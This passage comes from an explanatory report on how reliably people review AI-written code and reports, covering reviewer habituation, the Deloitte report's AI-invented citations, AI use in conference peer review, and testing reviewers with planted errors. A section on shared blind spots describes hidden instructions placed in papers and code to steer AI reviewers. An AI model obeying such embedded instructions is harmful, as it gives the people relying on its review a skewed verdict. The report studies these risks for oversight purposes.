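Questioning the model may not help much either. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment that seemed to show people and a language model doing better together than alone. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Hard questions probably caused the longer conversations, so this doesn't show that questioning the model does harm. Recchia and colleagues think many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise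 accepted the model's. This strategy raises the score, but it catches errors only where the person already knows better. An engineer who follows it checks the familiar database code and accepts the fee rules unchecked.

### What reviewers say and what they do

In a survey of programmers by Rahman and colleagues, 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving them. If one part of a change was probably fine but impossible to verify in time, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. But respondents reported using about the same number of methods to check difficult logic, an average of 2.9 for AI-written code and 3.0 for human-written code. For AI-written code, they said they ran or inspected tests more and relied less on the author's reasoning.

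These are answers to a questionnaire, and people tend to describe their work as they would like to do it. Experiments that label code as human or AI give less consistent results. Singh and colleagues found no statistically supported effect of the label on whether reviewers accepted the right revisions. After each choice between two fixes, Iannone and colleagues told participants which one supposedly came from a human and which from an AI. Some then switched to the supposedly human fix, but most ignored the information. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tang and colleagues in which 28 students did some kinds of checking more thoroughly when they knew that a language model had written the code.

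A language model had written both fixes, so the participants who switched rejected one because of a false label, not because they had found an error in it. Distrust of AI can make reviewers reject more work without making them any better at telling which work is wrong.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, used records from real projects to follow 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents, mostly in the first half of 2025. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Between the first tenth of people's reviews and the last tenth, comments attached to particular lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same period.

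Yu and colleagues think these reviewers were becoming habituated, approving out of habit after a run of good experiences. Their main reason is that comments fell most among the people whose approvals rose most. But reviewers mainly comment on things they want changed, so if the agents' code was getting better, a careful reviewer would also approve more of it and comment less. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality, and they acknowledge that real improvement would make the higher approval rate reasonable. The median time for a review to arrive also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this probably reflects time in a queue and is weak evidence of how long reviewers spent reading.

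Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found a trend in the opposite direction. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects accepted had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, close to the rate for human-written changes. Both results can be true, since one concerns how people review and the other whether anyone reviews at all. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that reasonable changes in method can reverse such trends. For example, for 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who looked was the developer who had set the agent to work. The rate of independent review for agents' work is higher or lower than the rate for human work depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

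The largest of these datasets comes from Bodkin and colleagues, who studied open-source AI projects at 224 organisations, with between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests in each quarter. They compared early 2024, before AI agents were common, with the period from late 2025 to mid-2026:

| | Early 2024 | By mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code submitted by a typical regular contributor | 100 | 283 |
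| Human comments per line, changes with no trace of AI | 100 | 46 |
| Human comments per line, changes with traces of AI | 100 | 36 |

(Each row starts from an index of 100. The last two rows share the same starting rate, because the researchers detected no AI-written changes in early 2024.)

Throughout the period, about 80% of changes with no trace of AI received a human review. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but weighting each contributor equally removed this gap. The fall in the comment rate was much larger, and it was almost as large for human-written code as for AI-written code. Contributors who used AI submitted about three times as much code as before. If the lower comment rate applied to all of that code, reviewers would be writing about as many comments in total as in early 2024.

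That looks more like overload than indifference. It could also mean that AI produces longer code for the same task, or that reviewers now leave small complaints to automated tools. A person who reads closely and finds nothing also leaves no trace in the records. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI-written code gets extra rounds of discussion, which fits the survey responses. The records support the claim that attention per line has fallen, but they don't show how many more errors get through as a result, because none of these studies counted the errors reviewers missed.

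An owner therefore learns little by asking engineers whether they are careful with AI-written code, because most will say yes and probably mean it.

### A reading procedure

The engineer can guard against some of these causes by reading in a particular order. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others, and no study has tested the whole procedure on AI-written code.

1. Form an answer before seeing the AI's. The engineer writes down what the clinic's fee rules require when a patient moves an appointment, then opens the billing module. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people followed fewer wrong suggestions from an AI when the software made them think first. One version did this by asking for their own decision before showing the suggestion. People liked the designs that worked best the least. On the other side, the participants in Recchia's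 experiment also gave an estimate first and still became more confident in wrong answers. They had little knowledge on which to base an estimate, so the step probably works only where the reviewer has a real answer to defend.

2. Trace the critical cases from beginning to end. The engineer picks the events that could cost the clinic most, such as a moved appointment, a part-payment or a card that fails halfway through, and follows the money through the code for each. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 55.2% said that being able to reason through all the critical cases was what most often satisfied them that an AI-written change was ready to approve, compared with 28.5% for human-written changes. That is opinion, but there is some older experimental support. In 1995 Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili found that graduate students caught more faults in software requirements when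 they read with specific scenarios in mind than when they used a general checklist or no method. Later attempts to repeat the result were mixed.

3. Run the work. A double bill that looks like a design decision on the page appears as two charges on a test patient's account. In 1987 Victor Basili and Richard Selby compared reading code with testing it. Professional programmers found more faults by reading, but the two methods tended to turn up different kinds of fault, which is a reason to do both. Running the system also has a limit that reading doesn't, because it reveals errors only in the cases that somebody thought to try. A legal brief can't be run, and the nearest equivalent is to open each cited case and read the passage it relies on.

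4. Limit the size of each batch. A study of about 2,500 reviews at the technology company Cisco, published in 2006 by a firm that sold review software, found that reviewers caught fewer defects per line when they took on more than a few hundred lines at once. This was a correlation, and large changes may differ from small ones in other ways. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes a controlled experiment in which developers reviewed either one large change or the same change split into coherent parts. Splitting it led to fewer false complaints, but not to more defects found. The case for small batches is therefore weaker than programmers usually assume, though Singh's result on complexity gives some reason to keep each piece simple.

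Suppose the clinic's billing module has 3,000 lines. At 400 lines an hour, reading it takes seven and a half of the 12 hours the scope allows for billing, which leaves four and a half for writing down expected charges, tracing cases and running the owner's twenty examples. If the agent had produced 10,000 lines for the same job, reading alone would take 25 hours. The engineer should then tell the owner that 12 hours is not enough for a full reading, rather than read faster and report as if nothing had changed.

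The order of the files also affects what reviewers find. *First Come First Served* (Enrico Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which the odds of finding a defect were 64% lower when its file came last in the review than when it came first. Review software commonly lists files alphabetically, so an engineer who follows the list will reach "billing" early and "refunds" late. It is worth spending a few minutes at the start sorting the files by how much money a mistake in each could cost, highest first.

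## When the reviewer uses AI to do the review

The clinic's engineer could also paste the billing module's 3,000 lines into an AI model without reading them and pass on its answer as a review. This would take about an hour. The owner would have paid for a person's judgement but received another model's output, which the owner could have bought directly for a few dollars.

That output might be good, since current models find many defects that people miss, and one could well notice the double billing. But the owner believes an engineer has read the code, so they won't hire another person to read it, as they could if they knew that only a model had. The engineer also can't explain the verdict on the billing without asking the model.

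### The Deloitte report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check the Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system that penalises welfare recipients who don't meet conditions such as looking for work. The price was A$439,000 ($289,000), according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

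In the corrected version of its report, *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), Deloitte concluded that it could not give assurance that the system followed the law. The department had documented more than 370 rules in the software without consistently linking them to legislation, and two faults had gone unnoticed for over five years.

Problems with the first version, dated July 4, 2025, came to light through its footnotes. Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed a reference to an unfamiliar book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor there. Rudge said the book was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret" (quoted in Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

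On August 22 a journalist sent the department a list of errors, later released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). Crawford had confirmed that two of the books cited under her name did not exist. An article by Carolyn Adams also seemed not to exist, and one by Terry Carney had the wrong title. Five days later the journalist reported more errors, which are in a separate release from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). Deloitte had quoted two sentences from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a federal court order that had no such paragraphs, and had misspelled the judge's name.

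Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of September 2, which the Department of Finance (2025) released. The firm had used a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's code, with the employment department's agreement. Just before delivering the report, its staff had also used AI to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete and format the citations, and this second use caused the errors. A model asked to complete a citation may invent the missing title and page numbers. This would explain why the invented books resembled real work, since Crawford had written blog posts with similar titles.

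A critic quoted in Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report* suspected that the claims in the text had never been based on any particular source. The department's files give this some support. Deloitte offered a 2014 article by Adams about the structure of Australia's information commissioner's office to replace the missing Adams article, which was about regulating behaviour through social security. Someone who had worked from a real source would presumably have cited that source instead.

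Deloitte told the finance department that its staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some but not all of the errors. Six weeks later, in Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), its chief executive accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion". The firm had also broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. The employment department complained that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed references without mentioning that AI had caused them, and demanded the last instalment back. Deloitte refunded A$97,587, about 22% of the price, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, an Australian Greens press release about a Senate hearing.

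The client had missed the errors too. Three days before the final report, an official listed several broken links in the footnotes as "formatting issues". Following links could not have exposed the invented books, because their citations had no links. The department's later line-by-line check was much better but still inconsistent. The department marked the same wrong report number as an error in one footnote and as accurate in another.

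Deloitte delivered a corrected report on September 26 after a review that used no AI, according to HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*. Deloitte had added a note about the code-analysis tool, but its list of changes did not include a disclosure of the AI use that caused the errors. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced that version on February 3, 2026 to make further corrections. The notice on its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page does not list those corrections.

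These errors came to light because anyone can look up a book. The department had hired Deloitte mainly to examine the system, but outsiders had no comparable way to check the AI-assisted analysis of the system's code. Deloitte maintained that the errors did not affect its findings. That may well be true, but readers of the report can't confirm it.

### How often reviewers use AI

Machine-learning conferences have some of the best figures on AI use in reviewing, because their organisers can analyse thousands of reviews and run experiments on the reviewers. In November 2025 Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, became suspicious of reviews from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They were unusually wordy and asked for non-standard statistical analyses, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*,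 a summary of a report in *Nature*. Neubig offered a reward to anyone who would scan the conference's submissions for AI-generated text. Pangram, which sells AI-detection software, classified 15,899 of the reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and found signs of AI use in more than half.

Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, used their own detector and found a similar figure for ICLR. They estimated 12% for the journal *Nature Communications*. But *Sem-Detect* (2026) shows how much such figures depend on the method. On reviews of about 600 ICLR papers, Pangram's detector classified 24% as fully AI-generated and 32% as written by a person and refined by AI. The Sem-Detect method put those shares at 5% and 61%. The two methods roughly agree that people wrote no more than half of the reviews unaided, but they differ on how many reviewers used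 AI for the judgement as well as the wording, which matters to an author whose paper is under review.

ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it. In an initial statement, its organisers said that reviewers who posted false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected, and promised to use detectors only to decide which reviews people should look at. According to ICLR's retrospective, the organisers eventually ran two detectors and told the academics overseeing each paper which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. Those academics could then consider this when judging a review's quality.

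In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned AI and others to one that allowed it for understanding papers and polishing text. Nobody who strongly preferred to use AI was put under the ban. The organisers hid an instruction in each paper telling AI models to include two particular phrases in any review. This caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The organisers deleted 795 reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by those reviewers. The chance of even one false accusation was about 1 in 10,000. The method detects only reviewers who upload the paper to an AI model and copy out its answer.

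The 506 were roughly 5% of the reviewers under the ban. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports on an anonymous survey taken afterwards, in which 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI. Of the reviewers allowed limited use, 36.5% had done something their policy explicitly prohibited, such as asking a model to identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Common reasons were heavy workloads and uncertainty about what was allowed. Only about 7% of the conference's reviewers responded, so the survey figures are rough.

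Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they randomly assigned willing reviewers to either the AI ban or the permissive policy. The policy made almost no difference to the scores papers received. This is limited evidence that AI does no harm, because the policy changed reviewers' behaviour only modestly. Pangram's detector classified 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy. With a gap that small, the experiment could have failed to detect an effect of AI use of about half a point on the six-point scale, in either direction. It also did not measure how many flaws reviewers missed.

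Paid annotators, whose judgements researchers use as a human standard for AI systems, have also used AI to do their work. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked 44 online workers to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that between 33% and 46% used a language model. In a later study, Veselovsky and colleagues roughly halved the rate by asking workers not to use language models and making it harder to copy and paste.

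### What AI adds to a human review

A ban also has a drawback, since AI can help a careful reviewer find more. The strongest evidence comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 105,000 women, which Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025. Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers than those working in the usual way, with a similar rate of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. If AI raised the clinic engineer's detection rate by the same proportion, from 60% to 77%, the review would be worth about $7,700 instead of $6,000. However, no AI had produced the mammograms, so the trial did not involve the kind of shared error that arises when one model checks another's code.

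An experiment at OpenAI came closer to the clinic's situation. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. The model caught more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review code. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone, but reported fewer that did not exist. The people therefore helped mostly by weeding out false alarms, which is worth paying for if the owner can't tell a false alarm from a real bug.

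Evidence from peer review is thinner. Kim and colleagues cite a test at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted, while GPT-4 could identify some such flaws. They also cite a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews by Thakkar and colleagues, in which an AI tool commented on drafts that reviewers had already written themselves. 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and judges who didn't know which reviews had been revised found them more informative.

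Starting from an AI review seems to work less well. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Rosalia Tufano and colleagues had 29 experts review programs with or without a model's review to start from. Those who had one agreed with most of its points, but concentrated on the places it mentioned instead of searching elsewhere. They found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. The clinic owner cares mainly about serious defects, so this result is evidence against letting the engineer start with the model's list. It is one small experiment with older models, though, and a stronger model might have listed the serious defects.

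In everyday use, developers ignore much of what AI reviewers write. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) cites research showing that developers accept only a minority of suggestions from CodeRabbit, a popular review tool, and that on agent-written code they adopt AI suggestions far less often than human ones. *Automated Code Review in Practice* (Cihan et al., 2025) reports a better result at one company, where developers resolved 73.8% of the AI's comments, though the average time to finish a change rose from just under six hours to more than eight. Acceptance is a poor measure of accuracy, because a busy developer may dismiss a correct warning or accept a pointless one that is easy to fix.

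Reviewers who use AI mostly find it helpful. At ICML, about 76% of reviewers who used AI said it saved time, and about the same share said it improved their reviews, while 12.5% said it made reviewing take longer. Some non-users thought that verifying a model's answer took as long as doing the work. Nearly 84% of users said they had verified the output very or extremely carefully. Deloitte's staff training also stressed careful verification.

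### Shared blind spots

Suppose the clinic's agent treats a moved appointment as a new booking because a lot of public code does so. The reviewer's model may not flag this if it was trained on much of the same code. Both models might also lack the clinic's fee rules. Switching to another company's model could help with the first problem, but the second can be solved only by giving the model the rules.

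Models from different companies can make the same mistakes, which makes a second model less useful as a check on the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A model may also favour its own style. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng (2024) found that language models rated their own writing above other text that people considered equally good.

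AI products often review their own work. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found 248,641 agent-written changes on GitHub that had received at least one AI review. In 84% of cases, the product that wrote the change also reviewed it. GitHub's Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own changes and 1.49 on those of other agents. This gives no sign of leniency, although the two sets of changes may have differed in size and difficulty. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could not test whether the AI writer and reviewer miss the same defects, because public records seldom show which model a product uses or which defects the code contains.

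Unlike a human reader, an AI reviewer may also follow instructions placed in the work it is reviewing. ICML's organisers used hidden instructions to catch cheats, and found that most models followed them more than 80% of the time. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 research papers with hidden text asking AI models for a favourable review. Even without intending to influence the review, an agent that wrote the clinic's system could leave a comment in the code, such as "billing logic verified, do not change", that makes a second model less likely to question it.

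### Terms for the clinic's engineer

The owner could forbid reviewers from using AI. This is the simplest rule to write, and it reduced AI use at ICML, but many reviewers there broke it, and the owner has no good way to detect violations. A ban also gives up the chance to catch extra defects that a model might find. It makes most sense for material that must stay confidential, such as patient records.

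Requiring reviewers to disclose their use of AI keeps the benefit of using it. ICLR requires reviewers to disclose any use of language models and holds them responsible for false statements that result. An engineer can still lie about using AI, as under a ban, but has less reason to when disclosed use is permitted. A false written disclosure, like a forged test log, is also hard to excuse.

The owner could instead allow AI for named steps, as the Australian department did, but the list needs a rule for any step it leaves out. The department assessed the risks of using AI to analyse code, but the errors came from formatting citations, a use nobody had thought to discuss. ICML's permissive policy also neither allowed nor forbade using AI to check a paper's technical correctness, which about 41% of surveyed reviewers under that policy did.

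Requiring a different model and a written record of the engineer's reasons deals more directly with shared blind spots. The record should say why each item passed, for example "moved a $120 visit from Monday to Thursday, expected one charge under fee rule 3, saw one charge". A model could write that sentence too, but anyone can repeat the test. The clinic's contract could combine these approaches:

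1. The engineer reads the billing code and writes down any findings before showing it to an AI model.
2. The engineer may then use a model from a different company than the agent's to look for more defects and to write tests, and gives it the clinic's fee rules.
3. For each item in the scope, the report names the model and version used, what the engineer gave it, and which findings came from it.
4. The engineer reproduces every defect reported and records a reason for every item passed.
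5. Patient records never go into an AI service. Code goes only to services that do not train on it and that limit how long they keep it.
6. Any other use of AI, including for summaries and references in the report, needs the owner's permission first.
7. The engineer answers for everything in the report, whichever tool produced it.

The first term costs the most, because it rules out the quickest way of working. The owner should expect to pay for the full reading and should be suspicious of an engineer who accepts this term for a much lower fee.

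### Signs of a generated review

*Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) reports that research on peer review associates AI-generated text with wordiness, generic phrases and a lack of technical detail. A code review, for example, might contain three pages about "robust error handling" and never mention moved appointments. But many human consultants also write like that, and a careful engineer may have a model polish a report based on 40 hours of reading. Kim and colleagues cite tests by Saha and colleagues in which detectors often classified reviews polished this way as AI-written. If a detector flags a report, the client therefore has reason to ask the reviewer questions but not to refuse payment.

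Details that don't match the system are stronger evidence. The report may name a file that doesn't exist, cite line 900 of a file with 600 lines, or recommend a fix for a feature the clinic never ordered. The Australian report had similar errors, such as a quotation from a paragraph beyond the end of the court order. An owner who can't read code can still look up five of the files the report mentions and check whether they exist and are long enough to contain the cited lines.

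Timing can also help show whether a reviewer relied on AI. AI reviews on GitHub typically arrive within minutes, and an engineer who receives 10,000 lines of code at noon and returns a finished report at two has not read them. A slow report doesn't prove that the reviewer read the code, since anyone can wait a week before sending it.

The owner can learn more by asking the engineer to share a screen for twenty minutes and move a test patient's appointment. An engineer who has done the work will know where to click and what the patient should owe before the invoice appears. One who only passed on a model's answer may still manage it, but will be seeing the result for the first time.

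## Testing the reviewer with planted errors, second readers and samples

A demonstration on a shared screen can show that the engineer has used the clinic's system, but not what share of its defects the engineer found. Most of the calculations for the clinic use an assumed share of 60%. An owner who can't read code can estimate the share instead, mainly by counting, though some methods need help from a second engineer.

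Asking reviewers how sure they are is a poor substitute for testing them. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without any obvious sign. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. They ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, or saw evidence of it and misread it.

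### Planted errors

Suppose a second engineer puts 20 known errors into a copy of the clinic's system, and the reviewer reports 14 of them. The estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval (roughly the range of true rates that fit this result) of about 48% to 85%. The true rate is therefore probably above the 40% at which a $4,000 review pays for itself, but the reviewer could be mediocre or excellent.

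The result can also be used to estimate how many real defects remain. If the reviewer also reported seven real defects, and finds real defects as easily as planted ones, the system had about 7/0.7 = 10 real defects, so about three remain. Using the two ends of the interval instead gives a range of one to eight remaining defects.

Catching a reviewer who approves work without checking it takes far fewer planted errors. An engineer who finds 60% of errors will miss all five planted errors only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵), so a report that mentions none of them is strong evidence that its writer hardly looked. If each error takes half an hour to plant, at $100 an hour, five cost $250 and 20 cost $1,000.

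The second engineer should have no connection with the reviewer. The owner can choose the errors by listing rules for the second engineer to break, such as "charge for cancellations up to 48 hours ahead instead of 24" or "let receptionists open clinical notes". The owner can also plant one error without an engineer's help, by writing $130 as the expected total for a $120 visit in one of the twenty worked examples. A reviewer who runs the examples will report a mismatch. This tests only whether the reviewer ran them, and the owner must correct the example before anyone changes the code to fit it.

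Whoever chooses the planted errors has a lot of control over a reviewer's score, because errors that are too easy to find make any reviewer look good. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was so basic that the models found nearly everything. Litvak then made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. On the final set, the best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) also found that almost every system caught more errors as they became more blatant.

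The most realistic planted errors are mistakes that the AI agent has made. If an early draft of its code billed moved appointments twice, the second engineer can put that code back. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes experiments on software requirements in which Briand and colleagues did something similar. Their four documents each contained 15 to 29 defects that people had made while writing the documents or found later in development. Some planted errors should be omissions, such as a missing refund function.

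*EduPanel* (2026) reports a trial of planted errors with people checking AI output. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos, then saw an AI system's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts knew the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. Although they had already scored every video themselves, they caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct scores. They were judging teaching, so the 44% can't be used to predict how many errors reviewers would catch in code.

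The researchers originally changed 34 scores but discarded eight as invalid test items. An error planted at the clinic could also turn out to be correct, for example if the fee rules allow the charge. The second engineer should therefore supply steps that reproduce each planted error, just as the reviewer must for a real one.

Planted errors must never reach patients. A safe procedure keeps them out of the clean version altogether:

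1. The second engineer saves the clean version, plants the errors in a copy and gives the owner a sealed list of their locations.
2. The reviewer receives the copy without its change history, which would show the latest edits.
3. The owner opens the list after the report arrives and counts how many planted errors it mentions.
4. The engineers repair the real defects in the clean version and delete the copy.
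5. A program lists every difference between the clean version before and after the repairs. Each difference should match a reported defect.
6. The reviewer checks the repairs, reruns the worked examples and signs off on the clean version by name.

### Two readers who work separately

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many errors two reviewers have missed. Suppose one engineer finds 12 errors in the clinic's system and another finds 10, and eight errors are on both lists. The second engineer found eight of the first one's 12, or two-thirds. If the second also found two-thirds of all the errors, then the total is

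12 × 10 / 8 = 15.

Together the engineers found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different errors, so about one remains.

The owner needs separate lists for this because the method, as *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains, uses the number of defects that only the first inspector found, the number that only the second found, and the number that both found. A single merged report loses this information. Someone also has to decide which entries describe the same defect, and a small change in that judgement can noticeably change the estimate. If only six of the entries match, the estimated total rises to 20 and the estimated number of defects still unfound rises from one to four.

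The estimate is too low when both readers find the same errors easy. Suppose the system has 20 errors, ten easy ones that each engineer finds 90% of the time and ten hard ones that each finds 30% of the time. On average, each engineer finds 12 errors, and nine of these are found by both. The formula gives 12 × 12 / 9 = 16. Together they have found 15, so the estimate implies that one error remains, when there are actually five. Most of the overlap comes from easy errors, which makes both engineers look better at finding hard ones than they are. The estimate also leaves out any errors that neither engineer can recognise.

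Statisticians have developed versions of the method that allow for this. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes models in which some bugs are easier to find, some testers are better, or both. But more complicated models need more data, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) reports that suitable estimates need at least four inspectors. Four full reviews would cost the clinic $16,000, more than the $10,000 it could expect to lose without any review.

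With only two readers, comparing results is more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If two engineers read the same code and list almost entirely different errors, many others probably remain. If their lists match closely, they may have found nearly everything, but they may also have the same blind spots or have talked to each other.

### Adding more readers

If two engineers each find 60% of errors independently, they both miss 40% × 40% = 16%. But if a fifth of the errors are invisible to everyone, perhaps because they involve billing rules that no engineer knows, engineers who find 60% of all errors must be finding 75% of the visible ones. Two of them would both miss the invisible 20% plus 25% × 25% × 80% = 5%, for a total of 25%. A third engineer would lower this only to about 21%.

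| Number of readers | Errors missed if readers are independent | Errors missed if a fifth are invisible to all | Value to the clinic of the last reader added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | $6,000 |
| 2 | 16% | 25% | $2,400 if independent, $1,500 if not |
| 3 | 6% | 21% | $960 if independent, $375 if not |

The last column assumes, as before, that one system in five has a serious defect that would cost $50,000. A second full reading for $4,000 isn't worth buying in either case. A second reading of the billing module alone, for $1,200, is worth buying if the readers are independent and the module contains at least half of the risk. If a fifth of errors are invisible, the module would have to contain at least 80% of the risk.

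Litvak's results show that real reviewers can be far from independent. If the eleven AI systems on the leaderboard had missed errors independently, together they should have missed about one error in 6,500. They missed seven in 100, and all seven were omissions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that the researchers reported all their measures, and no system pointed out that it was missing. Human experts can also miss the same errors. In the *EduPanel* trial, one biology video put DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first scored the video, but the AI caught the mistake.

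A second reader is therefore more useful if they work differently from the first. Running the same model three times on Litvak's papers found no additional errors. Refine.ink, a commercial tool, found only 57 errors, but it caught more of the errors the best model missed than any other system did. It cost about $50 a paper, compared with 30 cents for the best model. At the clinic, a receptionist who tries to book, move and refund appointments might find more new errors than a second engineer who reads the same files, because the receptionist knows what the system should do.

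### Checking a sample

The owner can do one kind of test, sampling, without an engineer. After a month's trial, the owner picks 60 invoices at random, recalculates them from the fee rules and finds no mistakes. An error rate of up to about 5% is still plausible, because if one invoice in 20 were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain no mistakes only about 5% of the time. If the clinic sends 2,000 invoices a month, up to about 100 could be wrong.

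When the sample contains no errors, this limit is about three divided by the sample size, so bringing it down to 1% would take 300 invoices. The limit holds only if the owner notices every mistake. If the owner notices only 60% of them, 60 apparently clean invoices are consistent with an error rate of about 8%.

A random sample can easily miss a serious defect that arises only in unusual cases. If 2% of patients move their appointments, a random sample of 60 invoices has a 30% chance of including none of theirs. The owner should take separate samples of moved, cancelled and part-paid appointments. If the system double-bills every moved appointment, the first one sampled will show the error.

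The owner can also sample the reviewer's work, as the pollution regulator in Gujarat did with its back-checks. A second engineer could repeat 60 randomly chosen tests that the reviewer recorded as passed. The owner should choose the tests after the review, so that the reviewer doesn't know which ones to take care over. This sample won't reveal tests that the reviewer should have run but didn't think of.

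### Planted threats in airport screening

Many airports use a system called threat image projection to test the staff who examine X-rays of baggage. It adds a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-rays of some passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether the image was planted.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed how 728 screeners at a European airport responded to about 1.2 million planted threat images over four years. Each screener had to see about 100 planted images before the scores were reliable enough for rough comparisons. Decisions with consequences for a screener, such as compulsory retraining, required more images. By the end of the study, the average score was so high that even a rough comparison required 189 images.

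Screeners who scored higher on planted images were also better at finding real objects in covert tests. In 1,184 of these tests, people tried to carry prohibited items through security, and screeners caught 79% of the items. They found a larger share of the planted images, so a screener who spots 90% of plants will probably catch fewer than 90% of real threats.

To have a good chance of distinguishing even a reviewer who finds 70% of errors from one who finds 50%, a tester needs about 90 planted errors for each. A clinic can't collect that many results for one freelancer, so it can use planted errors to catch someone who barely looked, but not to rank good engineers. A consulting firm or an online marketplace could collect enough over several jobs.

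Planting errors can also help reviewers find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a rare T or O among similar letters. Adding screens with known targets helped them find more of the real ones without increasing false alarms. But when all the added targets were Ts, students found no more Os than before. If the same holds for code, planting only billing errors would not help the clinic's engineer find a patient privacy flaw. The clinic should spread its planted errors across every part of the review's scope.

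### Gold-standard items in data annotation

Companies and researchers who pay people to label AI training data often mix in items whose correct labels they already know. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) reports that researchers consider these gold-standard items one of the most objective ways to measure a worker's performance. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), at least a fifth of each person's judgements were on hidden test questions. The researchers told people when they got one wrong. They removed anyone who failed more than a set share, such as 20%, and ignored all of that person's other answers.

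Gold items can also improve the work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) cites research by Harris, who found that workers were more accurate when rewards depended on their answers to gold items. The method suits annotation because each item takes little time and a computer can mark the answers. It suits code review less well, since a planted error can take half an hour to make and a person has to judge whether the reviewer's report describes it. The 2025 paper also recommends choosing gold questions whose answers are highly certain. Such questions are good for measuring care, but less useful for showing how someone handles difficult cases.

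### Inspections of audit firms

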